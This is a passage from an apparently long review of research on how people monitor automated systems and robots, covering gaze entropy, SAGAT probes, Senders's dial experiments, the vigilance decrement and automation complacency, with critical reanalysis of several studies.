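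Mumaw and Billman, who study airline pilots, also describe matching fixations to events, such as checking whether a pilot looked at the autothrottle's mode after it changed to one that no longer controls airspeed. This requires a log of what the aircraft did, synchronised with the gaze recording. When an operator supervises several robots, researchers can also time how long each robot waits for attention. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, list wait times as a measure of how efficiently operators allocate their attention.

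Fixation durations are harder to interpret. Some researchers take short fixations as a sign of skill, because expert pilots may need less time to read an instrument. Others treat fixations of around 100 milliseconds as searching and those above 240 milliseconds as deeper processing. A pilot with many short fixations could therefore be an expert reading instruments quickly or someone struggling to find the right information.

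### Transitions and entropy

To study the order of looks, analysts count how often a fixation on one area is followed by a fixation on each of the others, or by another on the same area. Dividing by the total for the starting area gives the transition probability pᵢⱼ, the chance that a fixation on area i is followed by one on area j. The share of all fixations that fall on area i is pᵢ. Two formulas from information theory then summarise the recording:

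Stationary gaze entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Gaze transition entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Stationary entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the operator spreads fixations over the areas. It is 0 if all fixations fall on one area and 1 if they are split equally between two. Transition entropy, also in bits, measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one. It is 0 if the current area always determines the next.

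Here are three operators who each give half their fixations to robot A and half to robot B:

| Order of fixations | Chance of switching robots | Stationary entropy | Transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, and so on | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| A, A, B, B, and so on | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Ten on A, ten on B, and so on | 10% | 1 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the operator stays with a robot 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time, so the transition entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47. If all fixations last equally long, the three operators have the same dwell shares and differ only in transition entropy.

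The table also shows that transition entropy is easy to misread. The operator in the second row scans as regularly as the one in the first, but gets the highest possible score because the formula accounts only for the previous fixation. An analyst might wrongly conclude that this person was looking around at random. A low score doesn't guarantee good monitoring either. The operator in the third row gets one but ignores each robot for ten fixations at a time, or about three seconds if each fixation lasts 0.3 seconds.

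In *Effects of Threat Visibility and Geographic Knowledge on Attention Allocation*, Maeng and Itoh (2025) tried these measures on 40 people supervising a simulated drone over the Akihabara district of Tokyo. The screen had two areas of interest, the drone's forward camera and a ground control display with a map. Each participant dealt with four emergencies: an approaching bird, a flock of birds on the route, a sudden strong wind and a burning building.

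Neither kind of entropy differed significantly between the emergencies, but the transition probabilities between the two displays did (p = .004). Participants were more likely to move from the camera to the map when they faced the single bird or the fire, and less likely with the flock. Maeng and Itoh suggest that one bird or a fixed column of smoke is easy to predict, which leaves time to plan a detour on the map, while a flock needs constant watching. If that is right, an interface designer could, for instance, show possible detours on the camera picture. Entropy did not reveal this difference, perhaps because two areas are too few, as Maeng and Itoh acknowledge.

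The transition results also seem inconsistent. After a fixation on the camera, the next one is either on the camera again or on the map, so the two probabilities must add to 1. A test for differences between emergencies should then give the same result for both, but the published test statistics are 0.29 for staying on the camera and 4.68 for moving to the map. Maeng and Itoh may have calculated the probabilities differently, but it would be wise to see the result repeated before designing anything around it.

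Gaze entropy differed between conditions in a laboratory study of multitasking. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 39 students who kept a moving target inside a square, watched four gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm, and answered radio messages. When the target was harder to control, transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19 and stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58. When the messages came more often, transition entropy rose from 0.19 to 0.22 and stationary entropy rose from 0.58 to 0.72.

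So one kind of extra work lowered entropy and another raised it, which casts doubt on Maeng and Itoh's tentative reading of high entropy as a sign of heavy mental load. Whether entropy rises or falls seems to depend on whether the extra work keeps the eyes in one place or draws them elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much Cui and colleagues could learn about the order of looks from transition entropy. Over a long recording, transition entropy can't exceed stationary entropy, so it tends to fall whenever people concentrate on one area. With the harder target, both measures fell by just under a fifth. Most of the drop in transition entropy could therefore come from where the students looked, which their dwell shares would have shown. The plain transition probabilities are easier to use. For example, they showed that students were less likely to look away from the target when it was hard to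 control.

### What a gaze recording can't settle

Airlines became interested in eye tracking after a series of accidents in which crews lost track of their speed, pitch or bank angle, or of what the autopilot was doing. Mumaw and Billman think eye tracking is useful for evaluating how well pilots monitor, but they object to relying on it alone.

Their most telling example is an experiment that Mumaw published with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens in 2007. Twenty pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 whose autopilot was in the wrong mode, so the aircraft would stay at cruising altitude when it was time to descend. Four pilots made sure the correct mode was on. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label showing the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain it.

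If scored on gaze alone, those nine pilots would have received credit for checking the mode. They may have looked at the label without registering it, or read it correctly without knowing what the mode does. An airline would want to know which, because a clearer display might help with the first problem, while the second calls for better training. The experimenters could find out whether the pilots knew enough to act only by asking them how each mode works.

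People can look at something without noticing it for several reasons. Pilots' minds wander, although research that Mumaw and Billman cite suggests that pilots can avoid this when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. A pilot may also be facing a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. And people can miss something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else or don't expect it. In a well-known experiment, almost half of the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman give a real example from the crash of Spanair flight 5022, where a visual check of the flaps before take-off failed to reveal that they were set wrongly.

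Peripheral vision causes the opposite error. A pilot can see that the airspeed is changing quickly, or that the other pilot has reached for a control, without looking directly at either. Usually the pilot then turns to look. The recording shows that look but not what prompted it, so an analyst could mistake it for part of a routine scan.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that control actions may be the "gold standard". A pilot who takes the action a situation calls for has most likely noticed the problem and understood it. This works well in a simulator, where an experimenter can create a problem. But an operator supervising reliable automation may go for hours without having to do anything, which leaves no actions to score. When an expected action doesn't come, gaze recordings, remarks to the other pilot and questions about how the system works can help show what went wrong.

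### Freezing the task to ask questions

The most widely used test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screen and asks the operator about the situation at that moment. In the hospital example, the operator might have to say where the robot with the tray was, whether its path crossed the patient's, and which robot would need help next. These questions cover Endsley's three levels of awareness. The experimenter scores the answers against the true state of the simulation.

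SAGAT can show whether people understand what they saw, which gaze recordings can't. But it requires freezing the task, which is impossible with a real car on a motorway, so it works only in simulations. Eisma and his co-workers also raise several objections to it.

People forget things while they answer. In one driving experiment, participants lost information during the roughly 14 seconds they needed to report where the other cars had been. Freezing the task to ask questions may also change how people do it afterwards, and a few freezes provide little information about the time between them. Some of what an operator knows is also hard to put into words. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking and may not be able to say what prompted the change.

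One objection to SAGAT is that operators don't need to remember what they can look up. In one planning exercise, teams communicated by voice alone, by video or by data link, and their SAGAT scores got worse as the communication got richer. A designer who went by these scores would choose voice alone and remove the tools people were using instead of memory.

Endsley has answered some of this. In her own experiments, the delay before answering and the interruption each had at most a minor effect on SAGAT scores. She also argued that people can recall information they processed automatically, that multiple-choice questions make this easier, and that participants remember more because they know questions are coming.

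I find the first two arguments more convincing than the third. People who try to memorise the display because they expect a test may not watch it as they would at work. Interruptions may also harm performance on the task even if, as she found, they hardly affect SAGAT scores. McGowan and Banbury's 2004 study, which Eisma cites, found that people did worse on a task when SAGAT interrupted it.

Endsley's case also rests on evidence that people with better awareness perform better. When she pooled published studies, the average correlation between SAGAT scores and performance was 0.46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 results reported in 38 of the papers, which used SAGAT and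 other awareness measures, the average correlation was 0.29.

Endsley left results out because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Knowing the battery temperature, for example, won't help an operator steer. But a researcher has to decide what is relevant before seeing which results are significant, or the average will be too high.

Bakdash (2021), with several of the same co-authors, later pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also reports a moderate positive association. Awareness scores seem to be related to performance, but too weakly to be used to judge an individual operator.

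### The Delft comparison

Eisma and his colleagues tested gaze recording and freeze questions on the same 86 students, who watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. In a simplified version of SAGAT, the screen went blank every 90 seconds and the students drew where each pointer had been.

Each student got three scores. The performance score was the percentage of crossings for which they pressed the key within half a second. The gaze score was the percentage for which they looked at the right dial within half a second. The freeze score was the percentage of pointers they drew on the correct side of the line.

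Students with higher gaze scores performed much better, with a correlation of 0.78. For the freeze score, the correlation was only 0.20. Gaze was less informative about single crossings, where the correlation with a key press was 0.31:

| | Pressed the key | Did not press |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the dial | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| Did not look at the dial | 28.4% | 71.6% |

Even in this simple task, students missed about two in five of the crossings they had looked at. They also seem to have caught more than a quarter of those they hadn't looked at, possibly through peripheral vision. The second figure is probably too high, because students used one key for all six dials and crossings came about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could count as a hit on another.

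The comparison also put the freeze questions at a disadvantage. The average freeze score was 57.7%, when guessing would give 50%. Each student answered for only 42 dials in total, so luck alone would spread the scores by about 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) even if all the students were equally aware. The actual spread was 8.6 points. The differences between students' freeze scores were therefore mostly luck, so the scores couldn't correlate strongly with any other measure. The gaze score covered about 600 crossings per student, so luck affected it far less.

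Low freeze scores don't necessarily mean that the students were watching badly, either. According to the sampling theory described earlier, a reading of the fastest dial is almost useless for estimating where its pointer is about a second later. A student could have looked at every dial at sensible intervals and still had to guess the fastest pointers' positions when the screen went blank.

The dials also suited gaze measurement better than most jobs do. There was nothing to understand about them, so students couldn't make the mistake of the 747 pilots who looked at the mode label and took no action. A pointer crossing a line also made it obvious which dial a student should have looked at. On a road, a person or an algorithm has to decide what matters before anyone can score a driver's gaze. Eisma and his co-workers give the example of a parked sports car whose front wheels are turned towards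 the traffic, which has to be recognised as a car that may pull out. They accept that gaze needs more testing in complex supervisory work, and that drivers sometimes look at a hazard and fail to see it.

The result is good evidence for using gaze when the operator's task is to detect simple, visible changes, but much weaker evidence about whether gaze would beat SAGAT when the operator has to understand what a robot is doing.

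### Asking operators why they looked

Neither gaze recordings nor awareness probes show why an operator looked somewhere. Zhou and colleagues built Attune to collect operators' own reasons and turn them into attention profiles. Each profile describes one operator's recurring gaze shifts and the reasons the operator gives for them. The researchers hope designers will eventually use these profiles to adjust how robots behave.

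They tried it on 12 novices recruited on a university campus. Each watched eight minutes of video that appeared to show two robots at work, with three camera feeds per robot. The videos were separate recordings of the same model of robot, played side by side. Four participants watched kitchen chores, four watched living-room activities and four watched a search for a missing person in a hallway. The starting points varied, so no two people saw the same combination of clips. Because the videos were recordings, participants could not step in to help a robot.

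Attune then picked out gaze shifts for the participant to explain. It used only the last five minutes, when people had settled into the task and their memories were fresher. The software divided this period into equal parts and looked in each for one shift between robots and one between two feeds of the same robot. It applied these rules:

- A shift from one feed to another counts if the gaze stayed on each for at least 100 milliseconds.
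- If the gaze crossed a third feed on the way for less than 100 milliseconds, the software ignores the third feed.
- If the gaze left the feeds for less than 200 milliseconds, the software ignores the gap. A longer absence counts as a shift to or from somewhere else.

Most of the gaze shifts were selected at random, but a few were chosen because they followed an especially long look, which made them less likely to be measurement errors.

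For each shift, participants could watch a replay that began five seconds before it, with their gaze drawn on the video. They then explained why they left the first feed and why they went to the second. The hospital operator might leave the gripper feed because the robot has put the tray down, and go to the other robot's head camera because that robot is approaching a person. If asked only why they looked at the second robot, they would probably not mention the tray. Participants also labelled the shift as "reactive" or "proactive", roughly bottom-up or top-down, and rated their confidence and the clarity of their memory.

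After a participant explained five to eight shifts, a language model grouped the explanations into possible patterns, such as leaving a view when the robot finishes handling an object. The participant could replay the shifts behind each pattern, then accept or rewrite it. A second language model used the approved patterns to suggest explanations for five more shifts, which the participant could also change. Finally, Attune wrote a summary of the participant's habits.

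Participants rated the summaries an average of 5.9 out of 7 for being "reflective and helpful". But people can recognise themselves in a description that would fit almost anyone, and Zhou and colleagues didn't systematically check the language models' accuracy. Five to eight shifts is also very little data for inferring someone's habits. One participant said that the suggestions saved time but took more mental effort, and that they would need to be 80% or 90% accurate before he or she preferred them to doing the work by hand.

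### What drew the participants' eyes

Zhou and colleagues also measured which robot behaviours attracted looks, without relying on operators' explanations. An activity's attraction score is the share of gaze shifts to the other robot that arrive while that robot is doing the activity, divided by the share of the session that the activity takes up. If a robot spends 10% of the session opening a drawer and 20% of the shifts arrive while it does so, the score is 2.0. If someone switched robots at random moments, every activity would score about 1.0.

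Fine gripper movements and actions with a clear goal scored above 1.0, while driving around and standing idle scored below it. This fits participants' own accounts of their attention, since half of them ranked the robot's behaviour as the most important cue. One participant became bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to have found something.

The score is unstable for brief activities. An activity that takes up 1% of eight minutes lasts less than five seconds. If a participant makes 50 shifts, one arrival during that activity gives it a score of 2.0, and no arrivals give it zero. The score also ignores how long people stay, because it counts only arrivals. A robot that holds someone's attention for two minutes after one shift would score low, even though a designer would want to know about it.

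To see whether the participants agreed, Zhou and colleagues ranked the activities by each person's scores and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if a large group's rankings are unrelated. For actions, W was 0.24 across all 12 people and between 0.54 and 0.70 among the four who watched each scenario. What people watch seems to depend heavily on the situation.

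That is probably true, but W exaggerates the difference because small groups agree more by chance. With unrelated rankings, W averages about 0.08 for 12 people and 0.25 for four. Converting W to the average correlation between two people's rankings corrects for this, and gives 0.17 overall and 0.39 to 0.60 within the scenarios. People who watched the same scenario also saw much the same actions, which makes their rankings more alike.

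For small movements, such as turning the wrist or extending the arm, W was only 0.14 overall (p = .07). Within the scenarios it ranged from 0.18 in the living room, which is no better than chance, to 0.57 in the hallway. People may really differ from one another, which would be a reason to make individual profiles. But each person watched a different combination of clips, and only once, so the differences could also come from the clips or the session.

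### Whether to believe the explanations

Some participants doubted their own answers. Two found it hard to separate what they remembered from what they could work out, because the replay had already shown them what happened next. Another couldn't tell whether Attune had helped them remember or, in their words, "makes me fake remember". This is a serious problem because an invented reason can sound as convincing as a real one. If someone sees their gaze jump to a moving arm in a replay, "I noticed the arm" is the obvious thing to say, whether or not it is true.

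Zhou and colleagues asked their questions after the task because asking during it would have interrupted it and might have changed where people looked. They treat the answers as reasons that participants endorse, without claiming that these caused the shifts. The confidence and memory ratings let participants report uncertainty, but someone who has unknowingly made up a reason may feel certain of it.

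One could test this by mixing in a few replays of shifts the participant never made. If people explained the false shifts as readily and confidently as the real ones, their explanations wouldn't be worth much. Another test is whether a profile predicts where the same person looks in a new video. Attune's suggestions for further shifts don't provide that test, because participants saw each suggestion before deciding whether it was right.

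To keep participants engaged, the experimenters told them to talk aloud to the robots while watching, which also complicates the study's gaze recordings. Some chatted continuously, as if the robots were companions, while others spoke only when they saw something worth a warning. People probably look at a robot while talking about it, so a difference in talkativeness could appear in the data as a difference in attention. Talking also takes effort, and one participant said it made the reasons for their gaze shifts harder to recall. There was no silent group, so the size of these effects can't be estimated from the study.

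Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying the method without talking and with experienced operators. Recording the same people on two different days would also help, since a hospital would gain little by adapting its robots to habits that change from one shift to the next. Even a stable habit might depend as much on the robot as on the operator. One participant said that most of the time they couldn't understand what the robot was trying to do. In that case, making the robot's intentions easier to read may work better than adapting it to the operator's habits.

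## Laboratory experiments on monitoring displays and automation

Senders tested his sampling theory in the 1960s by sitting people in front of a panel of dials. Each pointer moved unpredictably at its own bandwidth, and participants pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Senders filmed their eyes to work out which dial they were looking at.

### Senders's dials

Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. According to the theory, people should look at a dial 2W times a second, where W is the dial's bandwidth in hertz. The best-fitting line was 0.05 + 2.44W glances a second, with a correlation of 0.98, which looked like strong support for the theory.

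Senders then gave five high-school students six dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz and at least ten hours of practice. The relation was again almost linear (a correlation of 0.99), but the fitted line, 0.18 + 0.61W, was less than a third as steep as the theory requires. By this line, the students glanced at the slowest dial about every 5 seconds, when once every 17 seconds would have been enough. They glanced at the fastest dial about every 2 seconds, when they needed to look roughly once a second.

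The bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz on both panels, so under the theory, both groups needed 2.4 looks a second, and six dials should have been no harder to watch. Senders suspected that people forgot what the slow dials had shown and went back to check, which took time away from the fast ones. His other suggestion, that people also read a pointer's speed, can't explain the difference between the panels because it would halve the required rate on both.

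Part of the difference may come from how Senders counted glances. The four-dial line gives the fastest dial 51% of all glances. If successive looks at one dial count as a single glance, no dial can get more than 50%, because a glance at another dial has to come in between. The excess is small enough to be an error in the fitted line, but the four-dial counts may also have included repeated looks at the same dial. In that case, the two slopes don't measure quite the same thing.

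These experiments changed how some researchers read the older cockpit studies. Moray pointed out that Fitts's pilots might have looked at some instruments more often because the pointers moved faster, not because the instruments mattered more. Nobody could check this, because Fitts hadn't recorded what the instruments showed. Senders also couldn't test his conditional model, because he knew each dial's bandwidth but not where its pointer stood at the moment of a glance.

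### The 2018 replication

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) filled that gap by testing the 86 Delft students whose gaze and freeze scores appear in the previous section. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials moving at Senders's bandwidths. The eye tracker took 2,000 samples a second, compared with 12 film frames a second in the original experiment. The computer recorded every pointer's position in sync with the gaze.

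Participants looked at the dials in nearly the same pattern as before. The fitted line had a slope of about 0.6 and an intercept of about 0.2, and the average glance rates for the six dials correlated at 0.99 with Senders's.

That close match is odd, because Senders believed his theory applied only to people who had learned the bandwidths through long practice. "No novices need apply," he wrote. The Delft students were all novices, with 20 seconds of practice on a single dial, yet they already favoured the fast dials in the first 15 seconds of a video. The slope rose only from 0.61 to 0.68 over the seven videos.

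The pointer recordings suggest that where students looked depended on each pointer's current position and speed. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at pointers that were moving quickly, whether towards the threshold or away from it. When a normally slow pointer reached about 40 degrees a second, it drew about as much attention as the normally fast pointers did at that speed. A fixed schedule based on bandwidth can't produce these patterns, so Eisma and colleagues concluded that the students were conditional samplers.

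The students, though, seemed to respond to what a pointer was doing at that moment, which they could only know by seeing it from the corner of the eye. This differs somewhat from Senders's model of conditional sampling, in which the next look depends on what the operator saw at the last one. Senders thought he had ruled out the use of peripheral vision by spacing the dials widely and using thin pointers. Yet in 1955 he had himself found that people could distinguish pointer settings 45 degrees apart on a dial as much as 40 degrees from their line of sight.

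The arrangement of the dials also affected how often students looked at each one. Each video had a different arrangement, ranked by how far the eyes would have to travel to catch every crossing. The slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel. It was 0.44 in the arrangement that needed the most eye movement, where the fastest dials were in opposite corners. In that arrangement, students looked more often at slow dials in the middle. This fits the effort term in the SEEV model.

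There are other explanations. People tend to look at the middle of a screen whatever it shows. Each arrangement also appeared in only one video, with its own pointer movements, which could account for some of the difference. The slopes didn't fall steadily with effort either, since the two arrangements just below the most demanding one had slopes of 0.38 and 0.66. The practical effect was small. Students caught 53% of crossings with the easiest arrangement and 48% with the hardest, and rated their effort at 6.9 and 7.2 out of 10.

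In 2005, Michael Fleetwood varied value, SEEV's remaining term, in three experiments with five people each. Neither Senders nor the Delft group varied it. Fleetwood found that the points at stake affected the length of glances, as did bandwidth, a flashing dial and a delay before a new dial could be viewed.

### Hiding the other dials

If peripheral vision guides people to the fast dials, removing it should flatten the relation between a dial's bandwidth and how much people look at it. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this with 33 students, using the same seven videos cut to 60 seconds. Each student watched every video twice, once with the whole panel visible and once through a circular window that followed their gaze. The window was slightly larger than one dial and everything outside it was grey, so a student looking at one dial could not see the other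 five.

The relation nearly disappeared. The slope between bandwidth and glance rate fell from 0.47 to 0.095. Even the student with the steepest slope in the window condition reached only 0.34, below the average with the full panel. Pointer speed also stopped attracting looks. The table gives glances per second according to the fitted lines:

| | Slowest dial (0.03 Hz) | Fastest dial (0.48 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
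| Periodic sampling model | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Senders's six-dial experiments | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 2018 replication | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 2023, all dials visible | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2023, other dials hidden | 0.22 | 0.26 |

For sixty years, researchers took the linear relationship between bandwidth and looking as evidence that people learn how often each source changes and schedule their looks accordingly. Eisma and colleagues argue that the relationship is partly a by-product of motion. Fast dials move more and movement catches the eye, so people look at them more, even if they have learned nothing about them.

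They conclude that salience and bandwidth both guide looking. There was some learning even in the window condition, where the slope between bandwidth and the share of time on each dial rose from 10.0 to 16.3 percentage points per hertz between the first and last quarters of the minute. With the full panel, it rose from 28.4 to 35.7. By the end of a video, the slope without peripheral vision was somewhat under half the slope with the full panel.

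The surviving part may not all have been expectancy. An operator who has learned that a dial is fast should return to it more often. Averaged over the whole minute, the window condition kept about 41% of the slope for time spent but only 20% of the slope for glance rate, so much of what remained came from longer stays rather than more frequent returns. A student who looks at a busy pointer and waits for it to cross will stay longer even without any prior expectation about that dial.

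However, the experiment gave the students very little chance to form expectancies, because the dials changed places in every video and whatever they learned was out of date a minute later. Senders's participants had many hours to learn. Eisma and colleagues say that people might rely less on peripheral vision with more practice, and recommend repeating the experiment over days or weeks with one fixed arrangement.

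The window hid the dials' outlines as well as their movement, so students had to aim their eyes at places on a blank screen. Their glances became longer and they moved between dials less often. This more passive way of watching may explain some of the flattening. A version that left still pictures of the dials outside the window would separate the effect of losing motion from the effect of losing landmarks.

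Detection also fell, from 46.8% of crossings to 31.1%, but most of that drop could come from students pressing the spacebar less often in the window condition (0.37 times a second instead of 0.59). As in the earlier Delft comparison, some presses could count as hits by chance. By a rough calculation, someone pressing at random moments would score about 24% at the lower rate and 35% at the higher one. This problem doesn't affect the gaze results.

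All this makes SEEV's expectancy term harder to interpret. Modelers usually score expectancy by bandwidth, but on a panel of moving dials a high bandwidth also means more movement. If people look at the busy displays, an analyst can't tell whether expectancy or salience explains it. The difference matters when the movement isn't visible, as when an operator keeps each robot's feed in a separate browser tab. That operator is in much the same position as the students with the window, so a weight fitted to side-by-side dials will probably overstate how well the operator divides their looks among the feeds.

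### Mackworth's clock and the vigilance decrement

Norman Mackworth studied long watches with rare signals, unlike the dial experiments, in which something happened about once a second and a video lasted about a minute. During the Second World War he investigated why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch, and he built a deliberately monotonous task. For two hours, a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small, regular jumps, one a second. Occasionally, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, and the observer had to press a key.

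Observers caught roughly 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and just under 75% in each half-hour after that. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

The decline can begin sooner. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, cite experiments in which lifeguards became significantly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, regardless of experience.

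Researchers disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they monitor. One explanation, which goes back to Daniel Kahneman's work in the 1970s, is that monitoring is hard work and uses up attention, a limited resource, faster than it recovers. The other, associated with Ian Robertson and his colleagues in 1997, is that a repetitive task demands too little attention. People begin to respond automatically, their minds wander, and they miss signals.

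The two explanations imply opposite design changes. If watching drains operators, designers should make it easier, with clearer signals and fewer places to look. If it underloads them, that will make things worse, and they need more to do.

Experimenters can try to distinguish between the resource-depletion and mindlessness theories by making the signals harder to find. Performance should decline faster in the harder task if resources are being depleted, but more slowly if mindlessness is the cause, because a demanding task keeps people engaged. Experimenters have to compare the rate of decline, not just the level of performance, since a harder task produces more misses from the first minute under either theory. They can also stop people at random moments and ask what they were thinking about, or give them a short break and see how fast they recover.

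Each account is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. Sharpe and Tyndall note that performance can drop quickly and then recover after a short break or a change in the task, which one wouldn't expect if a resource had been exhausted. The mindlessness account doesn't explain why performance also declines in complex, engaging tasks that people can't do automatically.

In 2015, David Thomson and colleagues proposed an explanation that draws on both. They suggested that people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the start, but gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it drifts to their own thoughts. This would explain why a break helps so quickly. It also makes the contrast that the experiments relied on less clear, because a hard task and a dull one could each weaken control.

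Sharpe and Tyndall object that even this account doesn't fully explain why lapses are inevitable. They argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle, partly because the brain's sensitivity rises and falls several times a second. They are probably right that nobody attends perfectly. But a rhythm that is present from the first second doesn't explain why people do worse in the second half-hour than in the first, and employers need to understand that decline when they set the length of operators' shifts.

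Observers may detect fewer signals without losing sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from its absence. After half an hour with hardly any signals, an observer may reasonably decide that signals are rare and press the key only when certain. They will then miss more signals but also raise fewer false alarms. If misses go up and false alarms stay the same, the observer has lost sensitivity. The detection rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and only the loss of sensitivity calls for either explanation.

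### Missing the failures of an automated system

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who only had to watch, most operators have other work and a machine that does part of the monitoring for them. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, reproduced this situation in a desktop flight simulation. Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target centred and manually pumped fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored four gauges.

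In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed a gauge's pointer off centre. The automation usually detected and corrected each one in four seconds. When it didn't, the participant had to notice the malfunction and press a key. If the participant missed it too, it was corrected after ten seconds.

For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 of 16 (87.5%) for some and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the others. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The prediction was that constant reliability would make people complacent, even when that reliability was low. This was based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they keep meeting it in the same state.

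The variable-automation and constant-automation groups didn't differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. After the fourth block, the variable group detected more than 80% of the automation's failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In the last two blocks, the experimenters switched the automation off completely, so participants had to find every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but still didn't catch up with the variable group.

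The groups received the same instructions and had similar reaction times, and they detected failures at similar rates when monitoring manually. The variable group also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so its better monitoring did not come from neglecting those tasks.

A more surprising result is that people whose automation always caught 87.5% of malfunctions did no worse than those whose automation always caught 56.25%. Parasuraman and colleagues took this to mean that consistency matters and the level of reliability doesn't, at least within this range. This is the least secure part of the experiment, because the data could hide a considerable difference. If the groups were equal in size, only six people had each constant level, and those with the better automation had only two failures to detect per block, so each of them could score only 0%, 50% or 100% in a block.

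This matters because the worse system failed 3.5 times as often, so under the square-root rule described earlier, its operators should have checked it about 1.9 times as often. If they really didn't check it more often, they weren't adjusting to reliability at all, which would be a more serious problem than trusting a reliable system too much.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments of this kind with 40 people in all. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

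Complacency and the vigilance decrement both lead to missed signals, but different conditions seem to produce them. Mackworth's observers got worse over time even though they had nothing else to do, whereas participants in the flight simulation missed failures only when other tasks competed for their visual attention. The signals also differed in duration. A double jump lasted only a moment, while a gauge stayed off centre for up to ten seconds, so an operator who looked away briefly could still catch it. An employer who shortens shifts to reduce complacency may therefore be addressing the vigilance decrement instead.

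The instructions leave some doubt about whether "complacency" is the right word. The experimenters told all participants that the monitoring was automated and that they should focus on the tracking and the fuel, while also responding to any failure the automation missed. Someone who hardly looked at the gauges was arguably doing as asked. The instructions can't explain the difference between the groups, because both received them. But they make it hard to say that the constant group checked too little, since the variable group may have checked more than the instructions called for.

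A companion experiment in the 1992 report tested what people notice about a task after handing it to automation. Participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to the automation for ten minutes, and then took it back. When asked afterwards, they reported 50% of the small irregularities in the automated tracking, 40% of those in the gauge monitoring and 25% of those in the fuel management. They did the remaining tasks better while one was automated, although the benefit shrank with practice, and they were no worse at the automated task when they resumed it. Ten minutes is far too short to test Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, but the result suggests that a brief handover does not immediately harm performance.

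### How often people check

We can estimate how often participants looked at the gauges from the share of failures they caught, but only if we assume that they noticed every failure they looked at. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at all four gauges every 12.5 seconds would catch 80% of the failures, and every 20 seconds would catch half. If participants sometimes looked at a failure without noticing it, they must have looked more often than estimated.

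Eye tracking measures where operators look, which experimenters would otherwise have to assume. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied both where people looked and which failures they detected when the automation's reliability depended on the context. With both records, an experimenter can distinguish operators who rarely check from those who check sensibly but miss failures by chance.

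A look is usually enough to check a gauge. Many automated aids instead offer a conclusion, such as a diagnosis, and the operator must decide how much of the evidence to check before accepting it. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues studied that decision in experiments. In one, from 2008, 24 people supervised a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could call up the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, so the experimenters could record how much of the necessary information each person looked at before acting. This measures checking more directly than gaze does, because participants have to request each reading.

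Participants checked the aid's diagnoses less than they needed to. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, some followed it, usually those who had checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more thoroughly, though still not completely.

An operator who follows an aid's bad advice makes a commission error, and one who fails to act because the aid gave no warning makes an omission error. Both are forms of automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The finding on training is compatible with Manzey's result, which sounds more optimistic, if practice with failures makes people check more but not check everything.

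Requiring operators to open every reading would prevent only some commission errors. In later experiments, published in 2012, Manzey's group found that people followed wrong advice for three reasons. Some hadn't checked all the relevant readings. Some had seen a reading that contradicted the aid but discounted it. Others had opened the contradictory reading but apparently hadn't taken it in, as some of the 747 pilots may have done with the mode label.

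### What the experimenter decides in advance

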